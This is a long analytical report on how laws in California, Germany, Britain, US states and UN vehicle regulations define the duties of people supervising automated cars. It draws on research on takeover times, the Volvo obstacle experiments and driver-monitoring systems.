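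The rules have the same weakness on fatigue. Test drivers of vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more that carry goods must follow limits on working hours and enrol in drug and alcohol testing. The provisions for test drivers of ordinary cars contain neither requirement. A regulator could easily limit hours at the wheel, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

One clause in the California text also needs better drafting. It requires a test driver to have "situational awareness" *or* to be actively monitoring the vehicle and capable of immediate control. Under that wording alone, a driver might be able to claim situational awareness without monitoring anything, although the definition of a test driver calls for every test driver to monitor. A rule-maker copying the clause should replace the "or" with "and".

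### Supervisors outside the car

California divides the remote staff for cars with nobody in the driver's seat into two roles. A remote driver can steer, brake and accelerate the car in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, such as a different route, while the car keeps driving itself.

The DMV first proposed individual permits for both. Companies objected that remote assistants don't drive, and the department agreed. It also accepted that permits would be a burden in a job with high turnover. The deployment part of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* applies the same qualifications to remote staff once the public can use the cars.

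The table compares these jobs with the position of a person who owns a Level 2 car.

| Condition | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant | Owner of a Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Driver's seat | Outside the driver's seat | Outside the driver's seat | Driver's seat |
| Licence | Right class, held for three years | Right class, held for three years | Any valid licence | Ordinary licence |
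| Driving record | Limits on points, crashes and drink- or drug-driving | Same limits | No special limits | No special limits |
| Personal DMV permit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Special training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For remote drivers, the manufacturer must also describe how it assesses and reduces the risk of fatigue. Oddly, the rules don't require the same for a test driver in an ordinary car, who may have spent hours watching it drive itself.

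### Why Level 2 owners need no training

The last column of the table follows from the definition of an autonomous vehicle. The state's Vehicle Code, as quoted in a 2021 bill on LegiScan, excludes cars whose driver-assistance features can't drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". It lists features such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and traffic jam assistance. The current version, in Legalfina's *Section § 38750*, also limits autonomous vehicles to Levels 3 to 5.

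California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020) repeated the exclusion for systems that need constant control or active monitoring. The 2026 rules dropped that passage and rely on the SAE levels instead. Level 2 cars are still excluded because the new definition starts at Level 3 and the Vehicle Code still contains the exclusion.

The owner of a Level 2 car is therefore subject to ordinary driving law. Someone who buys a Tesla with Autopilot, the system used in one of the IIHS and MIT trials, can switch it on with their existing licence.

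The boundary depends on what the manufacturer is trying to build, which looks strange when two cars need the same amount of watching. Suppose a company is testing a prototype that it hopes will reach Level 4. The prototype still makes mistakes, so somebody has to watch it constantly, just as the owner of a Level 2 car has to watch theirs. The 2026 definition covers any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5, even if a person is monitoring it. The prototype's driver therefore needs a clean record, training and a permit, while the Level 2 owner needs none of these to do the same job.

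This gives a manufacturer a reason to describe an ambitious system as driver assistance. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV doesn't have to accept that description and may consider any relevant information when it decides whether a vehicle counts as autonomous, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage. But the rules don't set a test for settling disputed cases.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving owners out. At Level 2, the law already treats owners as the drivers for the whole trip and requires them to keep watching. Special certificates would also bring back Templeton's problem with borrowed and rented cars. And the trials with Volvo drivers suggest that the benefit of a warning about the system's limits could fade within weeks.

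These arguments are reasons not to make every owner qualify as a test driver. They are much weaker reasons to do nothing, because the evidence of growing distraction comes largely from people using Level 2 cars. A rule-maker could instead define the supervised car by the person's task, to include any car that steers itself for long periods and needs someone to watch it. The rule could then put most of the requirements on the car, which the manufacturer can change for every owner at once.

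California has similar requirements for autonomous vehicles that the public may use. According to the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Requirements*, a federal summary of the state's law, such a car must have an easy way to switch the automation on and off and an indicator that shows when it is on. If the system fails, the car must alert the driver and either let the driver take control or be able to stop by itself. These requirements apply to the vehicle, whereas the 2015 draft would have required each operator to get a certificate.

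### Germany's Level 3 driver

At Level 3, the car monitors the road, so the law has to define the duty of a person who may look away. Germany did this in June 2017 by amending its Road Traffic Act. Under section 1a, whoever switches on the automation and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even with no hands on the wheel.

Section 1b lets that driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, but he or she must remain alert enough to take over. The driver must take over without delay if the car requests it, or if he or she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

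The Act requires no extra licence or course. But it allows drivers to use the automation only for its intended purpose, so they have to learn the limits in the manufacturer's description. Someone who switches on a system meant for motorways in a town centre can't rely on the permission to look away.

It is fairly easy to establish whether the car made a takeover request, because the car can record when it made one. It is harder to decide what counts as "obvious circumstances". A burst tyre would presumably count, as would several other drivers sounding their horns. Faded lane markings might be obvious to someone watching the road but not to someone reading a newspaper, which the Act allows. Someone asleep would plainly fail to stay alert, but the Act doesn't list which waking activities would also breach that requirement.

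Germany's duty to notice obvious problems is useful because software can't alert the driver to a failure it hasn't detected. In the Tempe crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the warning came too late to help a driver who was relying on it. The German duty provides a human check on such failures, but a weak one, because a driver absorbed in a newspaper would probably have missed Herzberg too.

### Britain's user-in-charge

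Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate legal status, "user-in-charge", for a person in an authorised car who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so, because an authorised self-driving feature is on.

Under the Act, a car can be authorised only if it can drive safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A Level 2 car can't meet that condition, however its maker advertises it.

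The user-in-charge doesn't have to watch the road but must be licensed and fit to drive, because the law treats him or her as the driver for most other purposes. He or she also remains responsible for matters unrelated to how the car drives, such as insurance and the car's condition. If the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", the user-in-charge must take control within the period the car allows.

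In return, the user-in-charge has immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. The "authorised self-driving entity", usually the car's manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for the driving and answers to the regulator. The immunity stops when the transition period ends. Someone who sleeps through the request to take over is then responsible as the driver, even if they haven't touched the wheel.

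Germany and Britain differ most on failures where the car does not ask the person to take over. In the 2022 joint report that led to the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that a car's safety should not depend on the user-in-charge responding to events without a transition demand. This gives the user a clearer duty than Germany's "obvious circumstances", but it also removes the person as a backup for anything the car fails to notice, so safety depends heavily on whom and what the government authorises. The clearer duty seems better for a car that meets the British test, though Germany's rule might occasionally prevent a crash in a car that only nearly meets it.

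Parliament passed Britain's Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It planned small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, but these have no user-in-charge because nobody is at the wheel. On that timetable, the user-in-charge immunity isn't available to private motorists in October 2026, and a person using automation on a British motorway is still the driver in the ordinary sense.

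### When US states let the driver be absent

American states differ even on whether a licensed person has to be in the car. IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) lists the laws, regulations and policies specific to Levels 3 to 5 in the 50 states and the District of Columbia as of July 2026.

| Position on a licensed driver | Jurisdictions | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Driver may be absent, usually only at Levels 4 and 5 | 25 | Include Arizona, California, Florida, Nevada and Texas |
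| Somebody must be in the car at first | 3 | Arkansas, Kansas, District of Columbia |
| Licensed driver must always be in the car | 5 | Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Vermont |
| Driver may be absent, but the rules cover only certain work vehicles | 2 | Louisiana, Virginia |
| Public use allowed, licensed driver not addressed | 2 | Colorado, Montana |
| No specific rules listed | 14 | Include Illinois, New Jersey and Oregon |

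The five states that always require a licensed driver allow automated cars only for testing. Maine, Ohio and Washington also allow only testing, but a test car there can run without a licensed driver inside. A state can therefore keep automated cars from private buyers without requiring a person at the wheel.

Of the 25 states in the first row, 14 don't require a licensed driver for the exempted vehicles, according to IIHS. For the other 11, IIHS lists only that the driver or operator need not be in the vehicle, so those states could still require a licensed person elsewhere, as California does with its remote staff. The entries are short and may simplify some of the laws. Iowa's entry, for example, appears to exempt every automated driving system, which would include Level 3 cars that still need a person to take over.

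Kansas requires a licensed driver in Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles for the first 12 months, unless the vehicle carries no people or has no manual controls. The second exemption makes sense because a licensed person can't drive a car without controls. But it also lets a manufacturer avoid the supervised year by leaving out manual controls, which makes it harder for a person to take over if something goes wrong while the car is new.

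Arkansas has a shorter period but doesn't end it automatically. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Program Rules* (2020) require a licensed human operator in the vehicle for the first six months of an approved programme and limit each programme to three vehicles at once. After six months, the company may apply to the state commission to remove the operator, according to a summary by J. J. Keller, a transport compliance firm. This gives officials a chance to review the first six months. The District of Columbia also starts with a "test operator" in the vehicle, and the company can later request authority to use a remote one.

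### A driver reading a phone

Suppose a man is sitting at the wheel while his car drives itself along a motorway at 50 mph. He is holding his phone and reading a long message. Traffic is light, and the car is driving well.

In California, a person supervising a Level 2 car is its driver and must watch the road. The state also bans drivers from holding and using a phone. The driver needs no special training to switch on the automation, but both duties apply even when the car is driving well.

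A person supervising a Level 3 car in Germany may read while the system is operating within its limits, but must still notice a takeover request or an obvious problem and respond without delay. Germany bans drivers from holding a phone, and the person supervising still counts as the driver. The Road Traffic Act lets him look away but doesn't expressly lift that ban, so reading a message on the car's own screen would be legally safer.

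Britain's government made the same distinction in its April 2022 plans for self-driving cars. A person could watch a film on the built-in screen while the car drove itself, but using a hand-held phone would remain illegal. Once the 2024 Act is in operation, a user-in-charge would have immunity if the car broke the speed limit, but probably not for using a hand-held phone, because holding it has nothing to do with how the car drives.

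A test driver in California must monitor a prototype even if it might manage the whole trip alone. Reading a message on the built-in screen instead of a phone wouldn't satisfy that duty, since the driver would still be looking away from the road. The ban on hand-held phones also applies, because a test driver must obey traffic law while the automation is on. A driver who breaks these rules also creates a problem for the employer, which may test on public roads only with a driver who meets the state's requirements.

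## Manual override and the time needed to take over

The law assumes that the driver can take back control, whether he or she has to watch the road or may read until needed. Taking over requires controls that respond to the driver and enough time to use them. A regulator can specify the controls fairly precisely, but the time is harder to specify because it depends on what the driver was doing and whether the car gave any warning.

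### How an override works

Sensors measure the driver's steering and braking, and the software treats any input beyond a set threshold as an override. The simulator in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 2 degrees of steering.

If little force on the steering wheel is needed to override the system, a driver can swerve immediately, but a knee or a resting hand can also switch the system off. If the driver doesn't notice, nobody is steering the car. Requiring more force prevents these accidental shutoffs but makes the driver turn the wheel against resistance in an emergency.

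Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot show that their hands are on the wheel by turning it slightly, but turning it too hard switches the system off. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it "very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot." Another said the same sensitivity was useful in Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, because the driver's grip is enough to disengage the system if it jerks the wheel.

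*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets approval standards for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires manufacturers to specify how much steering force, applied for how long, overrides the system. This threshold must depend on whether the driver is attentive. A manufacturer could, for example, require less force from a driver who is looking at the road than from one who has leaned on the wheel while reading.

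Under the regulation, a driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its control of speed, but the system switches off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Braking without holding the wheel starts a takeover request, because switching off then would leave nobody steering. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that the driver is holding the wheel. Once the system is off, the car must not automatically switch to a lesser mode that keeps steering, because the driver might then be unsure who is in control.

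The driver's authority has two exceptions. The system may reduce or suppress an input that would create an imminent risk of collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. A rule that demanded "immediate" control without exceptions, as California's 2015 draft appeared to do, would forbid both. The exceptions are reasonable, but regulators should keep them narrow because the software may misjudge a hazard that the driver has judged correctly.

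### Requested and unprompted takeovers

A requested takeover, on which Level 3 depends, starts with the car's signal, so the driver doesn't need to have noticed anything beforehand.

In an unprompted takeover, the usual case at Level 2, the driver has to notice the hazard, realise that the car won't respond to it, and act. Even a driver who is watching the road and sees a stationary car ahead may reasonably wait for the automation to brake, because it has braked for other cars throughout the drive.

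When the car signals the driver to take over, engineers can measure the takeover time from that signal. If the driver takes over without a signal, engineers have to decide when the driver could first have seen the hazard, and the result depends heavily on what the driver expected. Rule-makers should therefore be wary of applying reaction times from one kind of takeover to the other.

### How long drivers take

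*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies measured how long people took to steer, brake or press a button after a takeover request or a hazard. The participants had been riding with their hands off the wheel, nearly always in a simulator.

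The studies produced 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In urgent situations, mostly those with at most eight seconds before a collision, the mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds. It was 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or when drivers had at least 15 seconds to spare. Drivers with more time often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a slow takeover may mean the driver is being careful.

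Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
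| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of signal come from five or fewer studies each. Even so, the table supports requiring that takeover requests use sound or vibration and that drivers not hold devices when they may have to take over urgently. Both requirements would be fairly easy to meet. Age had no consistent effect, which gives little support for an upper age limit on supervisors.

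The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is probably too optimistic for planning. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, and practice makes drivers faster. The averages exclude drivers who never responded. Only five studies used a real car. Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers, not the average one. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish how much time is safe.

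*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined takeovers without an emergency. The researchers put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers with another task were slower, and their times varied more.

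These drivers were under no pressure, so 25.7 seconds doesn't show how long someone would take with a lorry stopped ahead. But they had requests every minute or so and can hardly have forgotten that another was coming, whereas an ordinary driver might forget after an hour on the motorway. Neville Stanton told The Engineer, in *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, that designers should allow for the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

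Zhang and colleagues summarise other reviews that come closer to suggesting a specific time. A review of 11 studies considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, considered ten seconds adequate, though this depended on the driver and the situation. Ten seconds is therefore a defensible minimum for a requested takeover, although some drivers will need longer.

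### Control without awareness

Takeover time ends when the driver first steers, brakes or presses the button. By then the driver may understand what is happening, or may only have grabbed the wheel because an alarm went off.

A driver who has been reading has to look up, find the hazard, work out where the other vehicles are, choose what to do and take hold of the controls. The driver can do some of these things at the same time. But a driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane, and swerving without knowing could cause a different crash.

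A fast response can even be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues point to several experiments in which people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but steered or braked dangerously hard. A regulator who judged a system only by how quickly drivers touched the controls could favor systems that provoke these unsafe reactions.

Lee and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary supervision. Their 48 participants drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, both by hand and with Level 2 automation that let them take their hands off the wheel. Pedestrians approached the road and oncoming cars prepared to turn across it. Some continued into the driver's path, and others stopped in time. The researchers had told participants that the automation couldn't detect or respond to hazards.

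When driving by hand, most people reacted before the potential hazard became real, for example before a pedestrian stepped into the road. With the automation on, they tended to react only afterwards. Misplaced trust probably doesn't explain the delay, because they had no reason to expect the car to help. Perhaps drivers ease off the accelerator out of habit when driving by hand, but have to make a decision to override a system. In a real town, the delay would use up time that the driver might need.

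### Watching the road and still crashing

A supervising driver can be looking at a hazard and still fail to avoid it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a study by Volvo and its academic partners, reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for half an hour, until the car ahead changed lanes and revealed an obstacle. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

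In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analyse the same 76 drivers and describe the set-up in more detail. The test car, a Volvo XC90, followed another car at up to 70 km/h while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Drivers could first see the obstacle, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car, from about 11 seconds away as they came over a crest. The car in front then blocked the view until it pulled aside, when the obstacle was about three seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

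The participants were well prepared by the standards of ordinary car owners. The researchers told all of them to supervise continuously and intervene when necessary, and gave objects in the lane as an example of what the system couldn't handle. Sixty had classroom training. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder, and people then looked back at the road. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

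A requirement to keep hands on the wheel didn't reduce crashes either. Nine of the 30 drivers under this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who weren't. The requirement also didn't make drivers steer earlier. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

Trust in the automation was much more closely linked to crashing. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 46 drivers said after the test that they had highly trusted the automation to handle the situation. All 21 drivers who crashed were in this group, and none of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. Almost all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

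The answers about trust should be treated with some caution, because drivers gave them after they knew whether they had crashed. Those who had hit the inflatable car had a reason to say they thought the automation would stop. The drivers also knew they were in an experiment and may have assumed they would be kept safe. Most of those who crashed had also paid less attention to the road earlier in the drive, so the reminders hadn't made the drivers equally attentive throughout. Still, the crashes are hard to explain only by where drivers were looking or whether their hands were on the wheel.

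Keeping hands on the wheel may help more with other failures than with the kind in the Volvo result, where an obstacle is straight ahead and the driver has to decide that the car isn't going to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver holding the wheel might instinctively resist a sudden wrong turn by the automation. They also cite an experiment in which drivers who ignored attention reminders were required to hold the wheel, and this helped them deal with a car that drifted out of its lane.

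All the drivers in the experiment knew that they could steer or brake at any time. So a rule that requires an override lets the driver prevent a crash but does little to make it likely that they will. The rule should also require the car to warn the driver of hazards it detects and to brake by itself when a crash is near, even if the law still holds the driver responsible. Victor and colleagues go further and argue that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead and share control.

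### The UN rule for Level 3

UN Regulation No. 157, which some countries use to approve new types of car, is the most detailed attempt to make requested takeovers safe. It covers motorways and similar roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original version, in force from January 2021, applied to systems that drive at up to 60 km/h. A revision in force from January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

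The steps below follow the 2023 text. The United Nations treaty record lists further amendments in 2023, 2024, 2025 and January 2026, so anyone drafting a rule should check the numbers against the latest consolidated version.

**Checking that the driver is available.** The system can start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. While it runs, it must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, each within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, the car warns the driver immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. The car also issues a request if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

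This check establishes whether someone could respond, and it allows the driver to read or watch a film. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, instead requires the driver to pay attention to the road.

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, it must request a takeover by the driver early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request includes a visual signal together with sound, vibration or both. The car also switches off any film or game on its own screens. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include a physical warning such as vibration, unless the car is stationary.

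During a takeover request, the system keeps driving and may slow down. If the driver takes the wheel, the system checks for signs of attention, such as eyes on the road or the mirrors, before it hands over control. The driver can also take over at any time by steering beyond the threshold or braking while holding the wheel.

**Stopping if nobody responds.** The car must wait at least ten seconds after the start of the request before it begins to bring itself to a standstill, which the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It puts on its hazard lights and aims to slow down no harder than 4 metres per second squared, firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder, or otherwise in its lane. The driver isn't guaranteed ten seconds, because the car may start the manoeuvre at once if it or the system has a severe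 failure.

Suppose that a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed that he is available. The car could take 30 seconds to detect that he is asleep, warn him for 15 seconds, and then spend 10 seconds asking him to take over. It would not begin to stop until at least 55 seconds after it last confirmed that he was available. That is acceptable only if the car can drive safely without help for almost a minute.

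The regulation therefore gives the car responsibility for sudden hazards. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates. It must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, provided that vehicle didn't cut in too closely. If a pedestrian crosses in plain view, the car is required to avoid a collision only at speeds up to 60 km/h. At higher speeds it need only have ways of reducing the risk.

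The ten-second request also gives drivers an alert that they need to act, which the Volvo participants lacked. But checking drivers' eyes and hands can't show that they have understood the traffic. A driver could look at the road, take the wheel and still miss the reason for the request.

### Which hazards each time covers

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), a car travels 81 metres in 2.7 seconds, roughly the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. In ten seconds it travels 300 metres. If the driver then brakes hard on a dry road, at 7.5 metres per second squared, stopping takes another 60 metres. The total distance is therefore 141 metres if the driver starts braking after 2.7 seconds and 360 metres if the driver takes ten seconds.

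The table applies these distances to four hazards, assuming that the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes and that the driver doesn't steer round the hazard.

| Hazard | Distance at the start | Driver brakes after 2.7 seconds | Driver brakes after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes equally hard | 60 metres | Hits it | Hits it |
| The car in front changes lanes and reveals a stopped car | 90 metres | Brakes for only 9 metres before impact | Hits it before braking |
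| A stationary queue on a clear road | 200 metres | Stops with 59 metres to spare | Hits it before braking |
| Roadworks marked on the car's map | 1,000 metres | Stops easily | Stops easily |

In the second row, the hazard appears three seconds ahead, as it did on Volvo's test track. Braking does almost nothing, even if an average driver starts to respond as soon as the hazard appears. Steering might work if the next lane is free and the driver knows it.

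A Level 2 driver who is alert and expects to intervene can handle the third hazard and some similar ones. Nobody can reliably handle the first two after a delay of 2.7 seconds, so the car has to brake for them itself, even at Level 2 and regardless of who is legally responsible.

Ten seconds suits hazards that the car can predict or drive through safely while it waits, such as a motorway exit, worsening rain or the loss of one of several sensors. If nobody responds, the car also needs room to stop. At 30 metres per second, it travels 300 metres in ten seconds, then needs at least another 113 metres to brake at the regulation's target of no more than 4 metres per second squared. It would therefore have to request a takeover at least 413 metres before a planned exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres, which helps to explain why the first Level 3 systems worked only in slow traffic.

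### What became of Level 3 cars

Few people have been able to buy a Level 3 car. In March 2021, Honda began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a Level 3 system for traffic jams. That December, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the UN regulation for use at up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes began selling it in 2022. Nevada and California accepted a version limited to 40 mph in 2023. BMW released a similar system for the 7 Series in Germany in 2024, also limited to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised Drive Pilot's limit there to 95 km/h.

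Approval under the regulation doesn't automatically determine how national law treats a car. In Great Britain, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, approved cars designed for UK use should meet the threshold for self-driving, but officials decide case by case whether to list them.

According to press reports in January 2026, Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive, and was concentrating on Level 2 assistance instead. It is less certain whether Mercedes or its competitors had returned to Level 3 by late 2026. The withdrawal seems to have been commercial, and it isn't evidence that ten seconds was too short for drivers to take over. But few of the cars were sold and the system mostly worked at low speeds, so they provide little evidence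 about how ordinary owners respond to a takeover request at 130 km/h.

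## Monitoring the driver's attention

An employer or colleague may notice when a safety driver stops watching the road, but only the car monitors a private owner. At Level 3, a driver monitoring system has to establish that the driver could respond to a takeover request. At Level 2, it has to establish that the driver is paying attention now, which is harder. No sensor measures attention directly, so manufacturers infer it from the driver's hands and eyes.

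### What each sensor detects

The cheapest method uses a torque sensor in the steering column, which power steering needs anyway. A hand on the wheel resists or adds to the small movements that the automation makes. If the sensor detects no force from the hand for a while, the software classifies the driver as having let go. On a straight road a light grip produces hardly any force, so the car may warn someone who is holding the wheel properly.

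A capacitive steering wheel has electrodes in the rim, and a hand near them changes their electric field. The wheel can therefore detect a light touch even when the driver isn't turning it, which reduces false warnings. But it can't detect whether the driver is paying attention, and a driver with one hand on the wheel may be holding a phone in the other.

Cameras come closer to measuring attention. Most use infrared light so they work at night. Software uses the image to estimate which way the driver's head is facing, where the eyes are pointing, and how far and how long the eyelids close. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time in which the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil.

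| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Force on the wheel | A light grip, and where the driver is looking |
| Capacitive wheel | Contact with the rim | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera on the head | Direction of the face | Eyes lowered to a phone while the head faces forward |
| Camera on the gaze | Direction of the eyes | A wandering mind, and everything if the eyes aren't clearly visible |
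| Camera on the eyelids | How far and how long the eyes close | Early tiredness, and sometimes the difference between closed eyes and lowered ones |

None of these sensors can show that the driver has understood the scene. On Volvo's test track, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, and a gaze camera would have classed nearly all of them as attentive. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) also argues that eye tracking can't reveal whether a driver's mind is elsewhere. A more advanced monitor could check whether the driver had looked at specific hazards, such as a pedestrian. That would help, but it still wouldn't show whether the driver expected the car to brake.

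Some drivers also defeat monitors on purpose. A rule can make this harder by requiring the car to treat a driver it can't observe as inattentive. The automation should then stay off, or begin its warnings if it is already running.

### False alarms and missed lapses

Every monitor makes mistakes, and how many it makes depends on the quality of the sensor and how often drivers are inattentive. Suppose a monitor checks a driver once a minute over 6,000 minutes (100 hours) of automated driving, and the driver is inattentive in 5% of those minutes. The monitor detects 90% of the inattentive minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the attentive ones.

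*true alerts = 6,000 × 5% × 90% = 270*

*false alerts = 6,000 × 95% × 5% = 285*

More than half of the monitor's alerts are wrong, even though its error rates look acceptable. The driver is attentive for 19 of every 20 minutes, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alerts. He gets an alert about every 11 minutes and will soon suspect that the system is faulty.

The manufacturer could respond by making the monitor less sensitive. Suppose it now detects only 70% of inattentive minutes but wrongly flags just 1% of attentive ones.

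| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | Inattentive minutes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 270 | 285 | 30 |
| Softened | 210 | 57 | 90 |

Softening the warnings cuts false alerts by 80% but triples missed lapses. Customers notice the drop in false alerts on their next drive, but almost nobody notices the extra missed lapses, because most lapses end without a crash. A manufacturer that listens to its customers will therefore tend to soften the warnings, even if nobody at the company wants drivers to look away.

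Softening can also be safer. Suppose the driver has come to distrust the original monitor and responds to only half of its true alerts, but would respond to 90% of the softened monitor's. The driver would then correct 135 lapses with the original monitor and 189 with the softened one. A manufacturer that relies on this argument should have to produce data showing that drivers behave this way.

Careful drivers suffer most from false alarms. If the driver in the example were inattentive only 1% of the time, the original monitor would give 54 true alerts and 297 false ones. This makes complaints hard to interpret, since both the best and the worst drivers may find a monitor infuriating.

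Better sensors reduce both false alarms and missed lapses, and combining a camera with a capacitive steering wheel can do the same. Manufacturers can also make the first warning mild, so that a false one disturbs the driver little, and keep the loud warnings for lapses that continue. Waiting longer before the first warning also removes some false alarms, but not those with a lasting cause, such as low sun shining into the camera.

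### The UN rule for Level 2

UN Regulation No. 171, which sets approval standards for driver control assistance systems, uses this kind of escalation. The original 2024 text (on EUR-Lex) requires the system to monitor both hands and eyes. The system can activate only if it can monitor the driver, who must be in the driver's seat with the belt fastened. A driver who looks at the dashboard counts as looking away.

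The table gives the latest time each stage may begin, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. The deadlines for the first requests apply above 10 km/h.

| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Alert telling the driver to take control immediately | 13 seconds | No separate deadline |
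| Car begins its response to an unavailable driver | 18 seconds | 25 seconds |

If the car can confirm that the driver isn't looking away, it may delay the first hands-on request by up to five seconds, which postpones the later hands-off deadlines by the same amount. The manufacturer may skip stages or start with a stronger one. While a warning is active, the system can't begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change.

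In the last stage, the car brings itself to a safe stop. On a motorway, a car whose system can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower lane or an emergency lane, if that is possible and safe. After this happens once, the driver can switch the system on again. The regulation requires a lockout for the rest of the trip only for prolonged inattention, and at the latest when the car has begun this stopping response more than once.

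At 30 metres per second, a driver who picks up a phone travels 150 metres before the first warning is due and 540 metres before the car has to start its response. The sequence helps against sleep and long distraction but is far too slow for a hazard that appears three seconds ahead. For sudden hazards, the regulation requires automatic emergency braking and forbids the assistance system to switch it off. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have met that requirement.

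Some of the regulation's requirements are weak or vague. A look at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 200 milliseconds. The regulation requires a strategy for drivers who keep glancing up briefly and then looking away again, but leaves the details to the manufacturer. It also lets the manufacturer decide how to handle drowsiness, requiring "appropriate countermeasures" if the driver has given no input for a long time. If the car temporarily can't judge the driver's gaze, it must stay in its lane, but the regulation doesn't define how long "temporarily" is.

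#### Later versions

The UN has amended the regulation twice, mostly to let the systems do more. The first amendments, the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the purpose of those amendments as letting systems start manoeuvres themselves and skip requests for the driver to hold the wheel.

The UN's vehicle regulators adopted a further 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The 01 series could not take effect until six months after notification, so the 02 series is unlikely to bind anyone before the end of 2026. According to ETSC, the new rules let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, but the driver must keep their hands on the wheel except on motorways.

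The timings in the table come from the original text, and even those may change. In May 2026, a UN working group was considering a supplement that would amend that text's paragraphs on looking away, escalation and lockout. A legislator who wants to copy the timings should first check which series they come from.

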